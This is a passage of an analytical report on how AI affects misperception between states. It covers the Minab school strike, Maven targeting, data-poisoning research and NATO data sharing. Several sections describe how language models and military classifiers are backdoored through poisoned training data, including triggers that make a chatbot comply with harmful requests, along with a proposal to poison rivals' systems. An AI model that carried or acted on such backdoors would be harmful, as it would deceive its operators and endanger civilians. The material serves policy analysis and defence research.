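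Keeping such a database current takes a great deal of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and needed more than a year to update the critical information. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which according to The New York Times concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. With a limited number of analysts, some entries will always be old, and the Minab entry was likely to be one of them.

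MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which name places that the military must not attack. A planner who compares a target with the no-strike list may think she has made a second, independent check. But if nobody has recorded in the database that a building became a school, that omission will leave the building on the target list and off the no-strike list.

### The warnings and the reviews

Planners seem to have known that much of their data was old, so the strike may have been more than a record-keeping failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's finding that the platform for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as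 they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew they were approving strikes based on outdated records, although they didn't know that this building was a school.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had attacked while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Reuters also reports in its summary that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the planners had a second, more recent reason to strike, and the old database entry was only part of the cause.

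There were other chances to catch the error. When DIA data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A commander can also order "target vetting", in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Doctrine makes this step optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

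The New Indian Express, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that the collapse of negotiations with Iran left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. If the work took five ten-hour days, one person could have spent three minutes on each of 1,000 targets, compared with half an hour for a team of ten.

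Even so, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target. Multiple reviews are a strong safeguard only if the reviewers work from separate evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers notices a wrong label 80% of the time. If their evidence is separate, all five will miss it in only about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). If all five rely on the same database entry, they may miss it as often as a single reviewer does, in one case out of five. The investigators found high confidence in the military label at every stage, which suggests that the reviews of the Minab target were closer to the second situation. A Pentagon official involved in the inquiry concluded that one should never be too confident in one's intelligence, according to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*.

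### What part AI played

None of these accounts shows that AI chose the school. The military label was older than Maven, the decision-support system US forces used in the war. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from DIA data.

Maven's role in the war as a whole is clearer. At a Palantir conference in March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that the system merged intelligence, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how that unit should attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post reported the same month that Maven also helped to generate targets and rank them by priority. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people made the final decision on what to strike and when.

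Accounts of the language model Claude, which works with Maven, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that it "does not directly create targets" and instead helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The difference may partly be one of wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. Neither report says that Claude pointed to the school. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) says the school was on "preselected lists" of targets. That would fit better with the software ranking or displaying an old entry than with it discovering a new one.

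Officials seem to have changed their view of AI's role as the inquiry went on. In March they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. By September, Bloomberg's sources said investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Both accounts could be true if the software did not create the wrong label but people checked less because they had it. Some retellings give AI a much larger role. The headline of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, although the article's summary lists AI as one of several contributing causes.

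Some military staff had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. They apparently relied on it for a check that it may not have been making. This differs from the over-trust that researchers have measured in experiments, where people accept a machine's wrong answer. If Maven was not comparing the age of its records with recent images, the lack of a warning did not show that the records were current, but an officer in a hurry could easily have taken it as reassurance.

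Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. It is right that software isn't at fault for lacking a function it wasn't designed to have. But someone still had to make sure users knew what the software did not do, and no public source shows who had that job.

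If AI made the strike more likely, it was probably by speeding up the preparation of targets. Without software like Maven, Central Command might have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and a low-priority building next to a naval base might not have been among them. But it might instead have prepared the same number with more staff, or with even less care. Nobody can test this without knowing where the school ranked on the target list and how long people spent on it, and the Pentagon has released neither.

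Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should disqualify it. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced an AI project along these lines in June. A comparison with public images could well have flagged the Minab school, because it would not have depended on MIDB. But commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings, so a new alert will help only if someone has to respond to it before the strike can go ahead. Rivals may also adapt to such checks, for example by painting a playground outside a missile depot to keep it off the target list.

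### Error or intent?

The United States held a false belief about what Iran was doing in a building. Iran may then have misread what the United States had meant to do.

Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* reports that Major General Ali Abdollahi visited the school in November and said the Americans had full knowledge of its location and of the children inside. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state media report that relies on Iranian state media, says Tehran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

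These statements are weak evidence of what Iranian leaders privately believe, because a government at war gains sympathy by calling such a strike deliberate, whatever it thinks. But a sincere Iranian official could easily reach the same conclusion, since the physical evidence is almost the same whether the attacker was aiming at a school or at a supposed barracks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the building was the intended point of impact. That conclusion rules out a stray missile, an explanation that an attacker with less accurate weapons could offer. The attacker either meant to hit a school or was wrong about what the building was, and the victim can't see what the attacker believed.

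Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. Let *H* be the precise hit on the school. The odds that the strike was a deliberate attack on a school are

P(deliberate | *H*) / P(mistake | *H*) = [P(*H* | deliberate) / P(*H* | mistake)] × [P(deliberate) / P(mistake)].

A precise hit is about equally likely in both cases, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the second ratio, which describes what the observer believed before the strike.

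| Invented prior beliefs about any one school near a base | An American officer | An Iranian officer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US attacks it deliberately | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the US attacks it by mistake | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Conclusion after the strike | 100 to 1 for a mistake | 100 to 1 for intent |

Both officers reason correctly from the same evidence. The Iranian officer's belief that a mistake is unlikely is also reasonable. He knows that the United States has excellent satellites and that a play area had been visible on a public website for years, and he has probably never heard of MIDB. American competence makes an innocent explanation less believable to outsiders.

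Abdollahi's claim of full knowledge is partly true. An American analyst remarked in 2019 that the building had changed, but the Americans who fired on it seven years later had not heard of the remark. If Jervis is right that states see a rival as more centralised than it is, Tehran would tend to treat what one analyst knew as something "the Americans" knew. News of the remark could therefore strengthen the Iranian case that the strike was intentional, even though an American reader would tend to see it as evidence of a muddle.

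### Why the explanation is hard to believe

Washington could have offered an explanation early. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, according to an official who spoke to the Associated Press (2026). Yet on 7 March President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran." Two days later he said he didn't know enough about it and suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that hit the area. Munitions experts told CNN that Iran has none (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In June Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In July he said old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated".

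Nobody outside the White House can tell whether Trump believed his first claim. But Iran's leaders would know that their own forces had not fired the missile, so to them the first American account was plainly false, and they had little reason to trust the next one. The suggestion about generated images adds a newer problem, because a government can now dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, and Iran can do the same with any satellite picture that Washington publishes to defend itself.

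A government that had bombed a school on purpose would also blame bad data, so a rival learns very little from that explanation alone. To make it credible, Washington would have to release evidence that is hard to fake or damaging to reveal, such as the database entry, the dates of the images, the bypassed alerts and the record of who approved the target. Iran would also learn from this evidence how old American intelligence on its other bases is and how much detail American satellites can capture, which is a good reason for secrecy during a war. Washington might also stay silent for worse reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or legal liability, and Iran could not tell from the silence which reason applied.

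In this case, information was also kept secret within the American government. An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April, and Cohen reports that the command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that the DIA normally carries out after a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that failures going back years had caused the delay. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October, says that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon says only that the investigation continues. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require it to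 hand over the final report.

The evidence that the strike was an error comes mainly from leaks. These are fairly credible, because the officials behind them had little to gain from contradicting the president and satellite images confirm that the site changed. An Iranian official could still dismiss the leaks as a story planted to excuse a crime.

The mistake did not start the war, and none of this shows that it changed how Iran fought. Two governments already at war have little trust in each other to begin with. The same error would be more dangerous between states at peace that were trying to decide whether the other meant to attack.

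### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Such an error happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, killing three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, the CIA had used old maps and poor methods and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

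The embassy bombing closely resembles the Minab strike, and it could not be blamed on machine learning. In both cases an intelligence agency passed on a wrong identification, and the people who received it relied on a check that someone else was supposed to have made. The main difference is in what followed. The United States was not at war with China, and the head of the CIA publicly explained the failure in the same year. Beijing still rejected the American explanation, and crowds attacked US diplomatic buildings in China. Publishing the Minab report might therefore do little to persuade Tehran, but it would give other governments, which have less reason to assume the worst, better evidence than leaks for judging whether the strike was a mistake.

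## Poisoned training data as a weapon between states

The database entry behind the Minab strike was wrong because nobody had updated it. In data poisoning, a rival deliberately puts errors of its choosing into training data. The rival doesn't need to break into the finished system, because the developers build the fault into it when they train on the corrupted examples.

### Broad damage and hidden triggers

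The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model less accurate everywhere. If a rival's agent relabelled a third of the launchers in a training set as fuel trucks, the model would routinely confuse the two. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a research demonstration on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Corrupted training data changed the predicted doses for 75% of patients by an average of about 93%. Errors that large would probably show up in a test on clean data, so the developers could find them before anyone used the model.

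A backdoor is harder to find because it changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase in a document or a pattern painted on a vehicle. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a demonstration on software that detects malicious files. After researchers tampered with 1% of its training data, the software accepted 97% of the malicious files containing the trigger as harmless.

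An attacker can also choose a trigger that occurs only in war, such as a type of radio interference, so that years of peacetime testing never activate the backdoor. Developers usually take a general model and train it further for their own purpose. According to Hoffman, a backdoor in the general model can pass into the models built on it. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models in this way, so a rival might reach a classified system without entering a classified network.

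### The 2025 experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

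The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They repeated every combination three times because training involves chance. They then tested the models on 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger.

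The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

In an earlier experiment, researchers planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the training data. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need if planting a backdoor always required that share. It assumes each document is 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, the average for the poisoned documents.

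| Parameters | Usual amount of training text | Documents that make up 0.1% | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | about 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | about 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. A developer therefore can't count on a huge dataset to dilute the poison. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

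The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and this backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

According to Anthropic's summary, the main difficulty for attackers has always been getting any document they control into the dataset, not the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

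The result is limited evidence about military systems. The experiment used language models, which learn mostly from public web text. An army that trains a target-recognition model on its own satellite images gives an attacker much less chance to insert poisoned data, and there is no reason to expect the number 250 to apply there. Military chatbots are a closer match, because many are versions of commercial ones. But developers train a commercial model further before releasing it, to make it useful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this further training. They describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

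The backdoor in the experiment also only made the models produce gibberish, which an analyst would report as a fault. To create a misperception, a backdoor would have to produce a believable but false statement about a rival, and only in the circumstances the attacker had chosen. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant. Hershkovitz cites the experiment as showing that a few hundred samples can reliably compromise "even very large models", but this goes further than the evidence, because no model in the experiment had more than 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today.

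### A proposal to poison rivals' military AI

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should use poisoning this way. The Lieber Institute published the article on a West Point website that carries contributors' views without endorsing them.

Conti observes that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If American agencies corrupted those countries' training data in peacetime, through computer intrusion or human agents, the rivals' software might later misidentify American vehicles. Poisoning takes few resources, while the defender has to check everything. Conti expects a benefit even if the rival discovers the poisoning, because a military that distrusts its software may go back to slower human methods.

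Conti's legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the American role. Such action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition. He also argues that a Pentagon manual lets military intelligence units exploit foreign military technology under proper authority, although the manual doesn't define specific cyber techniques. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for this kind of cooperation between intelligence agencies and the military.

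He thinks the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but he would use its principles as a guide. By those principles, planners should poison only military systems, and only when they expect a concrete military advantage. They should also design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations.

This reasoning shows at most how a president could authorise poisoning under American law. A government that discovered the tampering would want to know whether it was a hostile act, and couldn't tell that from a presidential finding.

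Conti raises several objections to his own case for poisoning. The United States is especially exposed to retaliation in kind because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system harmed civilians, the rival could blame Washington. The rival might also keep using a system it knew to be damaged, and poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world. Conti thinks national security and the safety of American troops justify these risks, provided there is legal and ethical oversight. He also concedes that poisoning makes a particular mistake more likely but can't guarantee it.

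The proposal has a timing problem that these concessions don't resolve. Conti counts an adversary's delays, misfires and overcorrections among the benefits, which makes sense during a war. But he wants the poisoning done in peacetime, and the damaged system might first go wrong in a crisis, when a misfire could start a war that both governments are trying to avoid. Narrow triggers would reduce this danger if they worked as planned, but American agencies could hardly test them on the finished system inside a rival's headquarters.

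### When the poison works as planned

In the earlier example of hostile neighbours A and B, suppose A's intelligence service has secretly poisoned the training data for B's image software so that it misses launchers with a certain camouflage pattern. During a dispute, A's government sends 40 launchers to the border to show that it is serious, but B's software detects only 5.

B's leaders conclude that A is bluffing and refuse to compromise. A's leaders assume that B has counted all 40 launchers and is ready to fight anyway. Only a handful of officials in A know about the poisoning, and the diplomats who chose to send a signal are not among them. Each government therefore holds a false belief about the other, even though the poisoning worked as A's intelligence service intended. Hiding launchers is useful once a war has begun, but before that a state often wants its rival to see them.

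Even the few officials who know about the backdoor can't be sure it still works. Souly and colleagues had complete control of their models, yet when they continued training on clean text, their German-switching backdoor faded at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poison. One version weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. The researchers had only three cases to compare and did not propose a rule. An intelligence service would know far less about a rival's system, which the rival may have retrained, connected to a missile battery or passed to an ally since the poisoning. If A's leaders are counting on the backdoor to hide their forces, they may take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

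Secrecy also makes it hard to correct a mistake. If A's tampering causes B's software to wrongly report an attack, A's quickest way to calm B would be to explain what it had done. But A would have to admit to sabotage in the middle of a crisis, and B would have little reason to believe the rest of the explanation.

### When officials suspect tampering

A state that discovers tampering has to decide what to do with the system's warnings. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm in 90% of real attacks and on 1% of quiet nights. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01). Officials now learn that a rival may have poisoned the system. Assume that a poisoned version would be worthless and raise an alarm on half of all nights, whatever was happening. If officials put the chance of tampering at *q*, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by

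[0.90(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*] / [0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*].

| Chance that a rival poisoned the system | An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by | Silence divides the odds of an attack by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | 15 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

If officials suspect a 10% chance that the system has been tampered with, an alarm loses more than four fifths of its force as evidence. A sound system gives so few false alarms that even a small chance of tampering becomes the most likely explanation for an alarm when no attack is under way. Silence also becomes less reassuring, though the effect is smaller. Officials must then rely on what they already believed about the rival. Those who trust it may dismiss a real warning, and those who fear it can no longer take much comfort from the absence of an alarm. CSET warns that this kind of doubt may lead a government to escalate deliberately.

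The results in the table depend on what officials suspect, so a rumour could produce them without an actual attack. A state might get part of the benefit Conti hopes for merely by hinting that it had poisoned a rival's system, and the rival would have no quick way to find out whether this was true.

Hershkovitz worries that officials will mistake a triggered backdoor for ordinary drift, but they could just as easily mistake drift for sabotage. A sound model is most likely to fail from distribution shift during a crisis, which is also when a backdoor designed for war would be triggered. Jervis's hypothesis that states tend to see harm as intended suggests that many officials would suspect sabotage when the cause was drift.

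Hershkovitz treats lost confidence mainly as a harm, because leaders who suspect poisoning may slow down, overrule their systems or stop using them, and so lose the initiative. That is true when a missile warning leaves ten minutes to decide, but slower decisions would have been better in some of the cases described so far. If commanders had distrusted their data before the Minab strike, they might have looked at a recent photograph of the school.

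### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

Hoffman's paper explains why poisoning could make ordinary espionage more alarming. To fool a well-protected machine-learning system reliably, an attacker needs to know how that system works. The easiest time to learn this, or to plant a flaw, is while developers are still building the system, so an attacker has a reason to break into a rival's networks long before any planned attack.

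Defenders have a similar reason to break into a rival's networks. Developers can usually repair a flaw in ordinary software with a patch, but they have to retrain a model, and training it against one kind of deception may leave it open to another. Hoffman cites a study whose researchers broke 13 published defences. If no defence works against everything, a government will want to know which method of deception its rival intends to use, and the rival's own networks are the best place to find out.

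Suppose B's engineers discover that an intruder has copied files from the network where they train their air-defence software. A may have wanted to learn how good the software is, to protect its own systems, or to prepare a way past B's defences. The same traces fit all three explanations. B also can't be certain that the intruder changed nothing, and checking a large training set could take longer than the crisis lasts. B's generals may advise treating the intrusion as the first step of an attack.

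Hoffman calls this forecast speculative. It concerns software that defends computer networks, not software that judges a rival's plans. It also assumes that machine learning will become important to such defences and that its known weaknesses will persist. States have rarely responded to cyber operations with force, so there is good reason to doubt that one more intrusion would start a war. Hoffman counters this doubt with an argument by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who also wrote on misperception. They observe that cyber operations have grown in scope and scale over three decades, and argue that whatever has kept them below the level of war may not hold in a crisis.

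Hoffman recommends that the United States be cautious in its offensive operations and talk to its adversaries to clarify its intentions. The CSET brief on decision advantage goes a little further and urges Washington to commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. Both recommendations are hard to combine with Conti's plan, since a government can't easily reassure a rival about an operation it won't admit to. A promise of restraint alone may also do little to reduce B's suspicion, because B can't see whether A is refraining from poisoning its data.

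### Why tampering is hard to find

The INSS memorandum gives a pessimistic view of detecting poisoned data. Before training, developers can search the data for examples that look out of place, such as a launcher labeled "truck". This takes little effort and works against crude attacks, but it works badly when the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the examples too slightly for people or filters to detect. Strict filtering also discards genuine but unusual examples, which for an army might be the only three photographs of a rival's new missile.

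After training, developers can test the model itself. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a well-made backdoor, because a model with one typically scores within about 1% of a clean model. Random testing is also unlikely to hit the trigger. If one image in a million contained it, a test on 10,000 images would have about a 1% chance of including one. Specialists can instead search for small changes to the input that reliably make the model give a particular answer, or look for parts of the model that stay inactive on normal inputs. Both methods can expose a backdoor, but the first takes a lot of computing and assumes a small, stable trigger, and attackers can design backdoors to evade either.

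Hershkovitz reports that when less than 1% of the data is poisoned, many of the best detectors do little better than chance. The study he cites concerns AI that writes computer code, so the figure may not carry over to satellite images or intelligence reports. Anthropic is somewhat more hopeful and considers poisoning partly favourable to the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Only a defender who has the data gets this advantage, and a ministry that buys a finished model from a company may be able to inspect only the model.

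Prevention is more promising than detection, though it also has gaps. Developers can record where each item came from and who handled it, and use digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered a file since it was collected. But a signature can't show that the file was accurate to begin with. If a rival places decoys where a satellite will photograph them, the image will pass these checks because it came from a trusted source and nobody altered it.

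Another method is to train several models, for example five, on separate parts of the data and use the majority answer. If only one part is poisoned, the other four models can still produce the right majority answer. But if all five parts contain images from the same compromised supplier, all five models may make the same mistake. The reviewers in the Minab case similarly relied on one database entry.

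Repairing a poisoned model is slow. Engineers can try to remove the suspect parts of the model or the influence of particular training examples, but Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy. During a crisis there may be no time for this, and officials may not know which data to treat as verified. He therefore advises governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed, and to practise making decisions with outputs that are plausible but unreliable.

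### Has it happened?

No successful poisoning of a military AI system appears to be publicly confirmed. Hershkovitz calls poisoning an operational threat and presents four prominent cases, but none is an attack on a military system. Two are research demonstrations: the warfarin study and a 2023 project that showed outsiders could corrupt parts of Wikipedia and of large image collections before developers copied them. A third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. In 2016 users fed it racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

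Only the fourth case involves a state. Investigators have linked more than 180 fake news sites, known as the Pravda network, to Russia, and found over 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says this successfully poisons the training data of chatbots, which failed to warn users about the network's content. That is plausible, but a chatbot with clean training data can also repeat a false article it finds through a web search. The network's most direct targets are also the public and Wikipedia's readers, not an army's targeting software.

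The lack of a confirmed military case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and a government that found one might keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness or to study the attacker. Conti's article shows only that an American military lawyer thinks poisoning could be lawful and useful, but it gives Chinese and Russian officials who read it a reason to suspect that the United States has already tried it.

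## Sharing data among allies and with rivals

A government that doubts its own data can compare it with data from other governments, most obviously its allies. A rival could sometimes resolve the doubt faster, because it knows what its own forces are doing, but it has reasons to lie.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO depends on its 32 members for most of its intelligence. On 25 March 2025 its technology agency, the NCIA, finished buying a version of the Maven Smart System for the command that runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the purchase took six months from stating the requirement and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all the command's requirements in June 2026, and that NATO cleared it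 for its classified network. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on The Times, says the system merges data from across the alliance, follows Russian troop movements near NATO's eastern members and recommends where to send NATO units.

NATO members often attach conditions to the data they share. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, AI chief of NATO's Maven team, explains how the software enforces them. If a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the file keeps it out of the targeting displays, so nobody can use it there by mistake. This should make countries more willing to share. But it could also hide an image that would have saved a building from attack, such as a recent picture of a playground beside a supposed barracks.

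Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber force, said that Germany uses the findings of NATO's Maven but considers it unthinkable to give a company's staff access to its national data. dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* also quotes him as saying that Palantir employees operate the system at NATO, but a Palantir employee told SIGNAL Media that NATO personnel operate it.

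Mistrust of American suppliers grew after a military version of the Starlink satellite service stopped working on fast-moving Ukrainian platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. TVN24 reports that Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, while American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's Elon Musk gave different accounts. Even friendly governments can struggle to tell whether a restriction is technical or a deliberate signal.

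In July 2026 the French and German leaders signed a declaration to develop a European system for military data, starting from a French one called Arcadia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). NATO members may therefore soon watch the same border with different software. Palantir warned that Germany's absence from Maven could make it harder to operate with allies. German officials replied that their software would be compatible with NATO's systems, according to the Turkish news report *Alman ordusundan ABD'li Palantir'e "veri güvenliği" engeli*. Even systems that exchange files easily can produce opposite assessments of the same data.

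### Why AI may make alliance decisions harder

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg anticipated much of this dispute in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he argues that AI will strain allies' data sharing and decision-making.

Allies usually exchange finished intelligence, such as briefings that omit how the information was obtained. Machine learning needs much larger quantities of raw data, including image files and intercepted signals, which can reveal what a country's satellites and antennas can detect. A country may also fear how its partner will use the data. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Governments that are willing to share still face a technical problem, because an alliance may hold one type of data in different formats across hundreds of networks. The American military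 had not linked even its own databases involved in the Minab strike.

The second difficulty is reaching decisions in time. AI can detect a rival's movements sooner and can also help the rival move faster, so allied governments have less time to bargain over a response. NATO faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Its analysts had assumed that the Warsaw Pact needed 30 days to prepare an invasion, which left NATO's leaders a week to decide. When Soviet forces modernised, those estimates fell to 14 days for the Pact to prepare and four for NATO to decide. NATO then gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians. Lin-Greenberg thinks delegating authority could help again, but concedes that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments did not want.

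Allies will also differ in what they can see and what they trust. A country with good software may ask for a decision while one without it is still gathering facts. In a 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public, and opinion may have changed since, so the figures are a poor guide to what generals think now.

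A rival can poison the data of whichever ally protects its networks least, and the errors will spread to every system that uses that data. It can also fake a video of an allied leader questioning the alliance. Governments already fear that allies will abandon them or drag them into an unwanted war, so they might readily believe such a video.

The article reasons from alliance theory and past cases but does not test its predictions. NATO's quick purchase suggests that the technical obstacles were easier to overcome than one might expect, at least in its headquarters, but Daum's refusal suggests the political ones remain.

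### The Atlantic Council's scenarios

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied the next decade of military AI with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded the work. According to Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, the project began with published material and interviews, then tested its assumptions in a closed workshop in Washington. The scenarios that followed were based on whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened.

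| Scenario | Real advantage? | Rivals more threatened? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded opportunism | Yes | No | More sabotage and disinformation, but a low risk of escalation |
| Brave new world | Yes | Yes | Autonomous systems may fight too fast for people to intervene, and states build nuclear weapons to disable electronics |
| Minority report | No | Yes | Hype drives an arms race, and nuclear powers read routine exercises as cover for attack |
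| AI fatigue | No | No | A control case for comparison |

Kunertova considers the first scenario the most plausible and the last one the least plausible. "Minority report" bears most directly on misperception, because it is dangerous even if the AI doesn't work. If leaders merely believe that a rival can strike at machine speed, they will be less willing to wait to see whether an exercise ends on time.

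The workshop's participants also considered an attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. Most would respond first with diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and then with physical strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons. They found a nuclear burst over NATO territory unacceptable. They concluded that using AI does not in itself make an attack more escalatory, and that the target, damage and casualties matter more. But AI's speed and opacity could raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, partly because it is hard to tell interference from a malfunction in a complex system. Participants judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power.

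These are experts' opinions about how NATO should respond, so they are weak evidence of how Moscow would respond. Kunertova advises NATO not to move its red lines when a rival calls an AI-enabled attack an accident. This guards against false excuses, but it means NATO would respond to a rival whose software really had failed in the same way as to one that was lying.

### When two allies' systems disagree

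Suppose a rival announces a two-week exercise near an alliance's border and, unusually, brings field hospitals. One ally, which borders the rival, has trained its model on 30 years of intercepts and ground reports from that border. A distant ally has trained its model on satellite images of many armies' exercises around the world. The two training sets have no cases in common, and the figures below are invented.

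| Training data | Past gatherings with field hospitals | Followed by an attack | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border ally | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Distant ally | 96 | 2 | 2% |
| Both combined | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Both models summarise their data correctly, but the border ally's estimate is based on only four cases, and the distant ally's is based on armies that may behave differently from this one. Combining the data gives 5%, mainly because the distant ally supplied 24 times as many cases. The larger number is no reason to think those cases fit this border better.

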